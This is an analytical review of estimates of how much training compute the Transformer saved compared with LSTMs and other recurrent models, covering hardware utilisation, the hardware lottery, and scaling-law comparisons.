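Hardware utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. A design can save time by needing fewer FLOPs or by raising utilisation. Studies that compare designs only by FLOPs leave out the time saved by higher utilisation.

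To compare attention with LSTMs directly, Pöppel and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 162 million parameters, replaced its attention layers with LSTM layers, and trained each version on the same 15 billion tokens with eight H100s. They wrote their own LSTM software, which keeps the weights on the chip. A layer with several heads splits its hidden state into parts that are computed in parallel.

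| Model | Parameters | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 162 million | 2.9 hours | 17.9 |
| LSTM, 12 heads, new software | 164 million | 5.9 hours | 22.2 |
| LSTM, one head, new software | 190 million | 9.9 hours | 22.1 |
| LSTM, one head, Nvidia's software | 190 million | 4.5 hours | 25.8 |

By the rule C ≈ 6ND, the Transformer and the 12-head LSTM needed almost the same number of FLOPs, about 1.5 × 10¹⁹. A comparison by FLOPs would capture the Transformer's lower perplexity (17.9, against 22.2 for the LSTM) but not that it finished in half the time. The speed difference between attention and LSTM layers is more than twofold, because both models also have the same feed-forward layers, which run equally fast in each.

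The LSTM figures are less certain than they look. Nvidia's software gave much worse perplexity than the new software for the same design, and Pöppel and colleagues could not explain why. They also report slowdowns of about 25% with equal heads and 140% with one head in their text, but their table of training times implies much larger ones.

The 2017 translation results also mix the two kinds of saving, because their FLOP figures are chip time multiplied by an assumed speed (6.0 trillion operations per second for the M40). An LSTM that ran as slowly as Appleyard's simple version would appear to use 15 times as many operations as it did, and one that ran as fast as the optimised version would appear to use about 1.6 times as many. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) derives a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50 from these results, so its figure includes some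 of the Transformer's better use of hardware.

The first Transformer ran far from the roofline. Training it took about 10¹⁸ operations over 12 hours on eight P100s, which is 2.9 trillion per second per chip, or 27% of the peak. Its matrices were small, and the softmax and normalisation steps have low arithmetic intensity, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

### Training on many chips

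Training on several chips usually involves giving each one a copy of the model and a share of the batch, then averaging the gradients. The total batch can't grow without limit, so adding chips leaves fewer texts for each, which lowers the arithmetic intensity of an LSTM.

Diamos and colleagues measured this with a speech recogniser that had 48 recurrent layers and a fixed batch of 512 recordings. The Titan X has a ridge point of about 16 operations per byte. A recurrent layer needs around 32 recordings per chip to reach it, so 512 recordings are enough for 16 chips. Ordinary software scaled well up to 16 chips and much worse beyond that. When the weights were kept on the chip, speed grew almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to 128 chips with four recordings each, though the whole system still ran at only about 30% of its peak.

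A Transformer has less trouble here because even one long text per chip supplies hundreds or thousands of tokens to process at once. It also has an advantage when a model is too large for one chip and developers must divide its matrices among several, because the chips then have to exchange partial results. With a Transformer, they can exchange results for all tokens together, a few times per layer. With an LSTM, they have to do so at every step of the text, so even a short delay per exchange adds up over 1,000 tokens.

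Current training runs depend on this kind of parallel work. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Sanderson and colleagues put the run at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster.

### The hardware lottery

If the Transformer owes so much to GPUs, it may have succeeded because of the chips that happened to exist. Hooker (2020) calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had the key methods by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at large matrix multiplications, and the field advanced quickly only after researchers began using GPUs for them. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000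 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker also gives capsule networks, a design for recognising images, as an example of a possible loser. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of their operations don't reduce to matrix multiplication. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the argument to the Transformer. It treats attention as a graph network, which passes messages between connected items, with every token connected to every other. Graph networks with fewer connections need less arithmetic, yet they train orders of magnitude more slowly on current GPUs.

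The Transformer would still have been ahead of the LSTM on a machine that ran both designs at equal utilisation, at least at the size tested in the 2024 comparison and with a model whose other parts came from Transformer research. In that comparison, it had much lower perplexity than the LSTMs after the same number of tokens and nearly the same number of operations. The chip affects how long training takes, but not the resulting perplexity.

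Convolutional networks can also make excellent use of these chips, as the TPU measurements show, but the Transformer beat the convolutional translators of 2017 as well. A good fit with the hardware therefore doesn't fully explain the Transformer's advantage.

The designers chose operations that suited their chips, so "lottery" is also a slightly misleading word. An older form of attention computed its scores with a small neural network, and it worked better than unscaled dot products for long vectors. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products because fast matrix-multiplication software could compute them with less time and memory, then divided them by √d to fix their weakness with long vectors.

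The Transformer's lead would have been smaller on processors with fewer parallel units. Jouppi and colleagues found that the TPU ran one convolutional network 71 times as fast as an Intel processor of the same period, but one LSTM only 1.2 times as fast. Nvidia's K80 GPU ran another LSTM at less than half the Intel processor's speed. These tests measured how fast trained networks ran under strict time limits, so they are only a rough guide to training, but they suggest that LSTMs gained little from the move to parallel chips.

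The Transformer would have been much less practical ten years earlier. If chip speeds doubled every two years, eight chips from 2007 would have been 32 times slower than eight from 2017. The base model would have taken 16 days to train instead of 12 hours, and the big model nearly four months instead of 3.5 days. The 2017 paper reports results for about 20 variants, and training them one after another at 16 days each would have taken most of a year. Researchers in 2007 also lacked the Adam training algorithm, residual connections and layer normalisation, which all date from 2014 to 2016. With so little compute, the LSTM might have looked like the better choice, since Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

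The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the lottery argument. Parallel chips helped the Transformer overtake rival architectures sooner and by a wider margin. But it would probably have overtaken them on other hardware too, once budgets were big enough, because it made better predictions for the same number of operations.

### Chips and software for Transformers

After 2017, engineers also adapted software and chips to the Transformer. The best-known case is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022. Attention used GPUs less well than any other part of the Transformer, because standard software wrote the full table of scores to main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote the weights and read those back for the averages. With 16-bit numbers, that moves 8 bytes per pair of tokens. With heads of length 64, each pair needs 256 operations, so the intensity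 is about 32 operations per byte. The H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which puts its ridge point near 330. At an intensity of 32, it would use only a tenth of its peak.

FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory. For each block it computes the scores, updates a running total for the softmax and adds to the weighted average, so the full table of scores never goes to main memory. The result is the same as with standard attention. According to Pöppel and colleagues, FlashAttention-2 divides the work better among the parts of the chip, and FlashAttention-3 uses features that Nvidia introduced with the H100's generation, including 8-bit arithmetic.

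Nvidia also gave the H100 a feature called the Transformer Engine. It combines hardware and software to run a Transformer's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers where the loss of precision does little harm. Other model designs can use the same circuits, but only if they mostly do large matrix multiplications.

Chip makers have increased arithmetic speed faster than memory speed. On the P100, the LSTM in the worked example needed about 30 texts per chip to reach the ridge point. On the H100, with 16-bit numbers, it would need around 500 unless its software kept the weights on the chip.

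All this makes it harder for rival designs to compete. The specialised LSTM software of 2024 was up to 50 times as fast as a plain version in PyTorch, the most common programming framework for neural networks. A researcher who tests a new recurrent design with plain code may conclude that the design is inherently slow, when the code only lacks years of tuning. New hardware is even harder to obtain. Hooker says developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and notes that a chip pays off only if its use lasts more than three years. Chip makers therefore have good reason to design for models that are already successful.

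*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the result as a feedback loop, in which an efficient design attracts better tools and more investment until its dominance starts to look inevitable. It adds that this doesn't prove the alternatives were better. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built around Transformers could hold back designs such as text diffusion, which generates many tokens at once and refines them. The lock-in isn't complete, however, because recurrent designs that train in parallel can use the same matrix circuits. Software for one of them, gated linear attention, runs faster than FlashAttention-2.

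### Generating text

When a Transformer generates text, it loses most of the advantage it has in training. It produces one token at a time, so a chip serving a single user has to read the weights it uses again for each token, much as an LSTM rereads its weights at every step. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the intensity at about two operations per byte of weights, which leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle. Nvidia's RTX Spark, a platform for laptops and small desktops announced in June 2026, has a memory bandwidth of about 300 gigabytes per second. That bandwidth would limit a model that reads 70 gigabytes of weights per token to about four tokens per second, even if the chip could do arithmetic faster.

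Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can use each weight for all of them. It doesn't help with the stored keys and values, since every conversation has its own. To reduce this problem, DeepSeek designed V3 to compress the keys and values of all heads into one short vector. V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token of context, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stores 516. At 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. With the bandwidth of one H100, reading them takes about 2 milliseconds per new token instead of 17.

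V3 also divides its feed-forward layers into many "experts" and uses only a few for each token, so 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the Llama model. But the chips have to send tokens to one another to reach the right experts. With the network links that DeepSeek analysed, this traffic alone would limit generation to about 67 tokens per second for each user. Nvidia's newer GB200 system, with links 18 times as fast, would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200.

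Reasoning models make memory even more important because they generate many more tokens per question. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), reading from main memory takes about 100 times as much energy as reading from on-chip memory, and reducing data movement will bring more future gains than speeding up arithmetic. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) calls today's AI chips a "mismatch" for generating text and recommends work on memory and on faster connections between chips.

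Some companies already sell chips of this kind. Groq's LPX keeps all the data it is working on in fast on-chip memory and spreads a model across many chips, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains. If such chips become common, they may start to favour designs that store and move less data per token than the standard Transformer does.

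## How much compute did the Transformer save?

Published single-number estimates of the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain range from about 7 to 61. Much of the spread comes from comparing it with different older models.

### Matching an older translator

The largest figure comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They asked how much compute a newer method needs to reach a score that an older one has already reached. For translation, their older system was Seq2Seq, which Google researchers built from LSTMs in 2014. It compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-size state before translating it. It cost an estimated 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train and scored 34.8 BLEU from English to French. The Transformer's inventors told Hernandez and Brown that their base model passed that score about 20% of the way through its run of 3.3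 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so

gain = 4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

The Seq2Seq cost is for an ensemble of models. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list that accompanied the study, labels the entry "ensemble". The cost estimate originally comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which puts a single Seq2Seq model at about 8.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a fifth of the figure above. The factor of 61 therefore compares one partly trained Transformer with what must be five LSTM models working together. If the Transformer is compared with only one of those models, the same formula gives a factor of 12.

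A second inconsistency makes the Transformer's gain look smaller. The compute estimate for Seq2Seq assumes that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, while the estimate for the Transformer assumes about 90% of peak. OpenAI's own estimate for the 2017 paper is a third of the paper's figure for the big model. Assuming a third of peak speed for both models would roughly triple the gain, to a factor of about 37 over a single Seq2Seq model. The true gain would be somewhat higher still, because a single Seq2Seq model scores lower than five together, so the Transformer would have matched it sooner. OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three, so none of these figures is precise to two significant figures.

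Hernandez and Brown also compared the Transformer with GNMT, Google's recurrent translator of 2016. The big Transformer reached GNMT's score of 39.92 about 68% of the way through its training run, which gives a ninefold gain in compute efficiency. GNMT is the more informative baseline. It also consists of LSTMs, but it already had residual connections and a form of attention that let the decoder look back at the source sentence. Measuring from 2014 attributes three years of progress in translation to the Transformer, including the introduction of attention.

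### What ensembles do to the ratio

Sanderson and colleagues took their range of 20 to 50 from the table of training compute in the 2017 paper. The lower end is 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs divided by the base model's 3.3 × 10¹⁸, or 23. The upper end is 1.2 × 10²¹ divided by the big model's 2.3 × 10¹⁹, or 52. Sanderson and colleagues describe the first comparison as English to French, but Vaswani and colleagues list 7.7 × 10¹⁹ as the compute for an English-to-German system. The error matters little, because the base model did beat that system on English to German.

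The choice of system matters more. Both of the older costs belong to ensembles of ConvS2S, which is convolutional, so the range says nothing directly about recurrent networks. An ensemble also costs several times as much as one of its members, here about eight times, for a gain of around one BLEU point. The same cost table gives very different ratios when the older system is a single model:

| Older system | Cost ratio, German (base Transformer) | Cost ratio, French (big Transformer) |
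|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S ensemble | 23 | 52 |
| GNMT ensemble | 55 | 48 |
| ConvS2S, single | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| GNMT, single | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| MoE, single | 6.1 | 5.2 |

The single-model ratios underestimate the gain because they include the training that took the Transformer past the score of every system in the table. Hernandez and Brown count only the compute it needed to match GNMT's French score, which raises the ratio from 6.1 to 9. The ensemble ratios are probably too high, since training many copies is an inefficient way to use compute. All the ratios also partly reflect how well each system used its chips.

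### A scaling law with a Transformer term

Ho and colleagues estimated how much compute the Transformer saved by adding a term for it to the equation they had fitted to 231 published language models. Of those models, 103 were Transformers and most of the rest were recurrent networks.

1. Start from the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.
2. Replace N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow exponentially with the publication date Y: N_eff = N·exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·exp(b(Y − Y₀)). Here Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates of progress. If b corresponds to a doubling every year, a billion tokens in 2018 do the work of two billion in 2017.
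3. Multiply both reducible terms by a constant between 0 and 1 if the model is a Transformer, and leave them alone if it isn't. The loss of a Transformer is then s × (A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β), and the data determine s.
4. Compute the loss that the fitted equation predicts for a Transformer with some N and D. Then find how far N and D could shrink before the Transformer did no better than the other model, and convert the difference to compute with C ≈ 6ND.

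In the preprint, Ho and colleagues estimated s at about 0.954, meaning that a Transformer's reducible loss was 4.6% lower (95% interval 3.0% to 7.0%) than that of another model of the same size, data and date. This converts to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7).

Because the equation already includes a trend over time, it compares the Transformer with a non-Transformer from the same year, including whatever general improvements had arrived by then. This is much fairer than a comparison with a system three years older. But the recurrent networks in such a dataset are mostly old and the Transformers mostly new, so it is hard to separate the effect of the design from that of the date, and the smooth time trend can absorb part of a sudden gain from the Transformer.

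The estimate of 7.2 also assumes a compute budget of 10²⁵ FLOPs, which was typical of the largest models at the time but far more than anyone had used to train an LSTM. At 10²² FLOPs the estimate is 6.6. The equation uses the same exponents for both kinds of model, so the estimate could hardly change much with the budget.

### How 4.6% becomes a factor of seven

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a small improvement is expensive to buy with compute alone. If the reducible loss is proportional to 1/C^γ, then a method that cuts it by a fraction p is worth

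compute factor = (1/(1 − p))^(1/γ)

For a cut of 4.6%, the term in brackets is 1.048. Raising it to the power 1/γ gives only 1.4 with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, 2.6 with an exponent of 0.05, and about 7 with 0.024. The preprint's two numbers therefore imply a very flat curve, on which ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 5%.

The curve is so flat partly because Ho and colleagues generally set the irreducible loss E to zero, since they could not estimate it reliably from their data. This treats the whole loss as reducible. A model with a perplexity of 20 has a loss of 3.00, and cutting that by 4.6% lowers the perplexity to about 17.4. Chinchilla's formula sets E to 1.69, so the same drop removes about a tenth of the remaining 1.31. With the formula's steeper exponent, that is equivalent to only about doubling the compute. Chinchilla's E and exponent were fitted to different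 text, so this is not a rival estimate, but it shows that the factor depends as much on the assumed curve as on the measured improvement.

The same arithmetic explains the wide interval. If the exponent were exactly 0.024, a 3% cut would correspond to a factor of 3.6 and a 7% cut to a factor of 21. The exponent is also uncertain, which raises the upper end of the interval to 45.7.

### Who found a factor of 60?

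Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Neither version of that study does. The preprint estimates 7.2. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024, Ho and colleagues revised the cut in reducible loss to 5.4% and the gain to 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. At 10²² FLOPs the revised figure is 8.4. (The conclusion of the published version still gives a range of 3 to 46, which matches the preprint's interval.)

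Both versions do quote a factor of 61 as an example of such a gain, credited to Hernandez and Brown, and this is almost certainly the source of the 60. The mix-up matters because Gundlach and colleagues describe their own experimental result, a gain of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels, as slightly larger than earlier estimates. The 61 is for translation and is measured against an ensemble from 2014. The earlier estimate for language modelling is about a tenth of theirs, although it assumes a much larger compute budget.

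### How well did anyone tune the LSTMs?

Every estimate so far uses the older models' published scores without correction. Researchers usually tune a new design carefully but copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper, which makes the new design look better than it is. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, measured how large this effect can be. They used an automatic tuner to choose settings such as the learning rate, weight decay and the strength of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise the data. One search took about 1,500 trials.

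On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, a 2014 LSTM with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 78.4, while the tuned LSTM of the same size reached 58.3. Only part of this improvement came from tuning, because the newer model also had a newer kind of dropout, extra connections between layers, and shared vectors for representing tokens at the input and the output. Without the shared vectors, it reached 63.2. But it was still an LSTM, and it beat two supposedly better recurrent designs, one of which another team had found by automated search. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached the same conclusion with a plain LSTM, whose perplexity was 57.3.

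The fall in perplexity from 78.4 to 58.3 is a 6.8% reduction in loss, more than the 4.6% the preprint attributes to the Transformer. On the same flat curve, achieving that reduction by scaling alone would take nearly 20 times the compute. Penn Treebank is also one of the three benchmarks behind the Ho estimate, so differences in tuning directly affect the results in that dataset.

The Penn Treebank results suggest that a gap of a few per cent between published losses is not enough to establish which design is better. Melis and colleagues expected the same problem in translation, where the datasets are much larger and careful tuning takes much more compute. But the results don't show that tuning could have replaced the Transformer. Penn Treebank is so small that memorisation is the main problem, so better dropout helps there far more than it would on a large body of web text. Gundlach and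 colleagues got better results from their LSTM by switching dropout off altogether.

### A recurrent translator with the Transformer's methods

A Google team made that comparison the following year. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) built RNMT+ from GNMT by adding methods that had helped the Transformer: several attention heads instead of one, layer normalisation, and label smoothing, which trains a model not to be overconfident. They also rebuilt the encoder so that every layer read the sentence in both directions, made all the chips update the model in step, and raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Two of the Transformer's inventors, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, were on the team, so the Transformer in the comparison was unlikely to be badly trained.

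| | GNMT | Transformer, big | RNMT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, French | 38.95 | 40.73 | 41.00 |
| BLEU, German | 24.67 | 27.94 | 28.49 |
| Parameters | – | 375 million | 379 million |
| Operations per sentence pair, forward pass | – | 31.2 billion | 28.1 billion |
| Sentence pairs per second per chip | – | 50 | 30 |
| Chips × hours, French | – | 16 × 120 | 32 × 120 |
| Chips × hours, German | – | 16 × 48 | 32 × 40 |

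The recurrent model scored slightly higher on both tasks. It also needed about 8% fewer operations on French and 18% fewer on German, based on operations per sentence multiplied by the number of passes through the data, so the Transformer saved no FLOPs by comparison. The Transformer was still 2.0 times as efficient in chip-hours on French and 1.7 times on German, because it kept each chip busier. Chen and colleagues made up for the recurrent model's slower training by using twice as many chips.

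Removing the borrowed methods one at a time hurt both RNMT+ and the Transformer. Without multi-head attention, the French score fell by 0.6 points for RNMT+ and 0.9 for the Transformer. Without synchronised updates, RNMT+ lost 1.3 points and the Transformer's training became unstable. Neither model could train stably without layer normalisation. The 2017 comparison with GNMT therefore measured the combined effect of several methods, many of which also work in a recurrent network.

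The team also paired each architecture's encoder with the other's decoder. A Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12, while a recurrent encoder with a Transformer decoder scored only 39.92. The decoder resembles a language model, since it predicts each word from the ones before it, so on this evidence the Transformer looked weaker at the kind of prediction that later made it famous.

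These results don't carry over easily to language modelling. RNMT+ still used attention to read the source sentence, so it didn't have to fit that sentence into its memory. The operation counts assume sentences of 50 tokens, a length that an LSTM's memory handles well. In the 2024 language-modelling test by Pöppel and colleagues, the Transformer was clearly better for the same number of operations. Ho and colleagues did not control for context length, and they warn that tests on contexts of more than about 1,000 tokens may favour Transformers more than tests on shorter contexts do.

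### The estimates compared

For someone choosing a design in 2017, the most defensible estimate is that the Transformer reduced compute by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 compared with a good single recurrent system. The compute figures for single translation models and the language-modelling fit both support that range, though each has large errors. The factors of 61 and 50 are poor measures of the architecture's contribution because both depend on ensembles. The share of the saving that came from replacing recurrence, rather than from the training methods that arrived with the Transformer, depends on the task. In translation, nearly all of the saving in operations seems to have come from the training methods.

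The scale column gives training FLOPs for the Transformer. The last row uses ratios calculated from the training figures above.

| Estimate | Baseline | Scale | What was held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 (Hernandez and Brown) | Seq2Seq ensemble, 2014 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | French score of 34.8 |
| 9 (Hernandez and Brown) | GNMT, single model, 2016 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | French score of 39.92 |
| 20 to 50 (Sanderson and colleagues) | ConvS2S ensembles, 2017 | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ | Score, roughly; the Transformer's was 0.5 to 0.9 higher |
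| 7.2, 95% interval 3.3 to 45.7 (Ho and colleagues, preprint) | Average non-Transformer of the same date | 10²⁵, extrapolated | Predicted loss on three text benchmarks |
| 9.6, 90% interval 4.3 to 34.5 (Ho and colleagues, published version) | Average non-Transformer of the same date | 10²⁵, extrapolated | Predicted loss on three text benchmarks |
| 0.8 to 0.9 in operations, 1.7 to 2.0 in chip-hours (Chen and colleagues) | RNMT+, 2018 | 1 to 3 × 10¹⁹ | Data, model size and most training methods; RNMT+ scored 0.3 to 0.6 higher |

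## Does the Transformer's advantage grow with compute?

Ho and colleagues fitted an equation that gives Transformers and older models the same exponents, so it can't show whether the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Finding out requires fitting a separate curve for each design.

### The gain when the exponents differ

Suppose that an LSTM trained with compute C has a reducible loss of k_L·C^(−a_L), and that a Transformer has k_T·C^(−a_T). Each k sets the height of a curve, and each a is its scaling exponent. If the compute-equivalent gain is f, the Transformer matches the LSTM's loss with only C/f:

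k_L·C^(−a_L) = k_T·(C/f)^(−a_T)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (k_L/k_T)^(1/a_T) · C^(1 − a_L/a_T)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every compute budget. If the Transformer's exponent is larger, the gain grows without limit as compute increases.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to their own training runs, with the irreducible loss set at 1.9. They got 39.7·C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2·C^(−0.093) for a modern Transformer. If C is the LSTM's budget, the formula gives f(C) ≈ 0.00024·C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.9. If C is instead the Transformer's budget, the gain is about 0.0000094·C^0.39 and grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase. The table's figures are approximate because they are calculated from these rounded constants, and the rows beyond 10¹⁷ FLOPs are mostly extrapolation.

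| Budget (FLOPs) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Gain, if this is the LSTM's budget | Gain, if this is the Transformer's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.78 | 4.16 | 14 | 37 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.73 | 26 | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.71 | 3.09 | 94 | 540 |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 2.68 | 340 | 3,200 |

The gap in loss stays near 0.6 throughout the table, while the gain rises enormously. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so closing the same gap takes increasing amounts of compute. If both curves had the LSTM's exponent, the gap would shrink from 0.56 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs to 0.22 at 10²².

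### Early signs in text and speech

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained LSTMs and Transformers of a range of sizes on the same web text, with the same context of 1,024 tokens. They plotted the loss against the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. The LSTMs did as well as Transformers of the same size on tokens near the start of the context, but did worse on later tokens.

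A token late in the context has more text before it, which makes it easier to predict. Kaplan and colleagues found that a Transformer's loss falls roughly as a power law in the token's position, with a larger exponent for larger models. Bigger Transformers therefore benefit more from a long context, which an LSTM's fixed-size memory can't fully hold. This is a plausible reason for the gap between the two to widen with scale. But the comparison was by parameter count, so it yields no compute-equivalent gain and doesn't measure how fast the gap widens.

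The first compute exponents for both the LSTM and the Transformer came from speech models. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, used 23,000 hours of voice commands collected by Amazon. Their models received a hundred snapshots of the sound per second and learned to predict the next ones. The LSTM and Transformer versions differed only in the middle part of the network, which combines information over time.

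The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the Transformer's reducible loss fell faster with compute, with an exponent of 0.197 compared with 0.167 for the LSTM. Halving that loss took 34 times the compute with a Transformer and 64 times with an LSTM. Both curves levelled off towards the same irreducible loss, as they should if that loss is a property of the recordings.

By the formula above, the gain in speech grows as C^0.15, or about 1.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. This is much slower than the growth Gundlach and colleagues found for text. Droppo and Elibol used one learning-rate schedule for all their models and gave no error range for either exponent, so the 0.03 difference between them may partly reflect how well that schedule suited each design.

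### The 2025 experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain why AI had apparently become so much more efficient since 2012 even though most of the individual improvements they tested gave only small gains. They suspected that a few improvements had produced larger gains as compute budgets rose, and the main candidate was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Their study first appeared in November 2025, and a revision with somewhat different numbers followed a year later. The figures here are from the revision unless marked otherwise.

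They trained Transformers and LSTMs on C4, a large collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. Each model trained on up to 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual rule of thumb, so that no run stopped before reaching its most efficient point. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths and fitted a rule for choosing the rate at any size. The final runs took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

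The LSTM had a single layer and mostly used the settings Melis and colleagues recommended in 2017. A two-layer version did worse at every size and had a lower exponent. Droppo and Elibol had also found that LSTMs work best with about one layer per 256 units of width, and most of the LSTMs here were no wider than 256 units.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the higher of two loss thresholds, and 29 times as much to reach the lower one. In the first version of the study, the ratios were 6.3 at a loss of 5.3 and 26 at a loss of 4.4. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew within the range the experiments covered.

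Two other comparisons in the same study suggest that the method doesn't produce different slopes for every change in architecture or training. The 2017-style Transformer, without the four later refinements, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent, an older and simpler method, also barely changed the slope.

### From 29 to 352

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the Transformer's gain to a factor of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023. They estimate that all the advances they considered gave a combined gain of 3,360 by 2023. Since such gains multiply, they compare shares on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer accounts for log 352 / log 3,360, or 72%. The rest comes from a better split between parameters and data, later refinements to the Transformer, and mixture-of-experts layers like those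 in DeepSeek V3, which they credit with a factor of two based on other studies.

Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023. The 3,360-fold estimate leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small improvements, or errors in either estimate. The team that produced the 3,360-fold estimate had reported 6,930 in the first version of its study, about twice as much.

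The 352 is hard to compare with other estimates without knowing whose compute budget it refers to. The fitted curves reproduce it if the Transformer's budget is about 10²² FLOPs, which is typical of notable models around 2023 but not of the largest. The table above gives 3,200 for that budget because it uses the modern Transformer. The curves give about 1,300 for the 2017-style version. Gundlach and colleagues then assume that its developers split compute between parameters and data in the way that was usual before 2022. That split wastes some of the budget and reduces the gain to 352.

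Their result conflicts sharply with the estimate by Ho and colleagues, who put the gain at 9.6 for a budget of 10²⁵ FLOPs. These curves imply a gain of more than 1,000 at that budget, whether it is spent on the Transformer or the LSTM. The two studies would disagree much less at small budgets. Nearly all of the conflict comes from whether the exponents are equal.

### Progress measured against what?

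If the gain depends on compute, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that have the same mixture-of-experts design but use more compute each year, in line with the historical trend. Compared with LSTMs, the series improves by 63% a year. The formula gives about the same rate, because the gain over an LSTM grows roughly as the cube root of the Transformer's compute, which increases 4.1-fold a year, and the cube root of 4.1 is 1.6.

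That progress comes only from comparing each larger model with an LSTM that would fall further behind. Compared with a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the same series shows a constant twofold gain and no annual improvement. So a researcher could keep measuring rapid progress relative to LSTMs long after model design had stopped improving.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses the first version's figures to compare the gains as compute budgets grew with the gains if budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The total gain over an LSTM reached a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025 as budgets grew, while the same inventions would have been worth a factor of 155 at the fixed budget.

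Forethought also objects that the gain from mixture-of-experts layers may not be constant. It cites one study that found a 7-fold advantage over dense models at 10²² FLOPs and another that found a 20-fold advantage at 10²⁰ FLOPs. In both, the advantage keeps growing with compute. If either is right, progress relative to dense Transformers was not zero in the example. This would not affect the argument about baselines, but it would reduce the Transformer's share of the total gain.

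### Evidence that exponents hardly change

Other experiments suggest that a new architecture lowers the loss curve without making it steeper. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models on growing amounts of data. For language modelling, they compared two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which perform several layers of computation within each time step. As the amount of data grew, the loss of all three fell with almost exactly the same exponent, 0.0656. In speech recognition, a recurrent network and an LSTM with an attention-based decoder also shared an exponent. Hestness and colleagues reported finding nothing that changed the exponent.

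None of their models was a Transformer, however. The nearest thing to a direct test is in translation. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained three kinds of model, each with about 300 million parameters, on up to 512 million pairs of English and German sentences. One was a standard Transformer with an encoder and a decoder, one had only a decoder, and one was a hybrid with a Transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder, following Chen and colleagues. They fitted

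L = α(1/D + c)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, c reflects the limited capacity of the model, and p is the data exponent. A shared p of 0.285 fitted all three.

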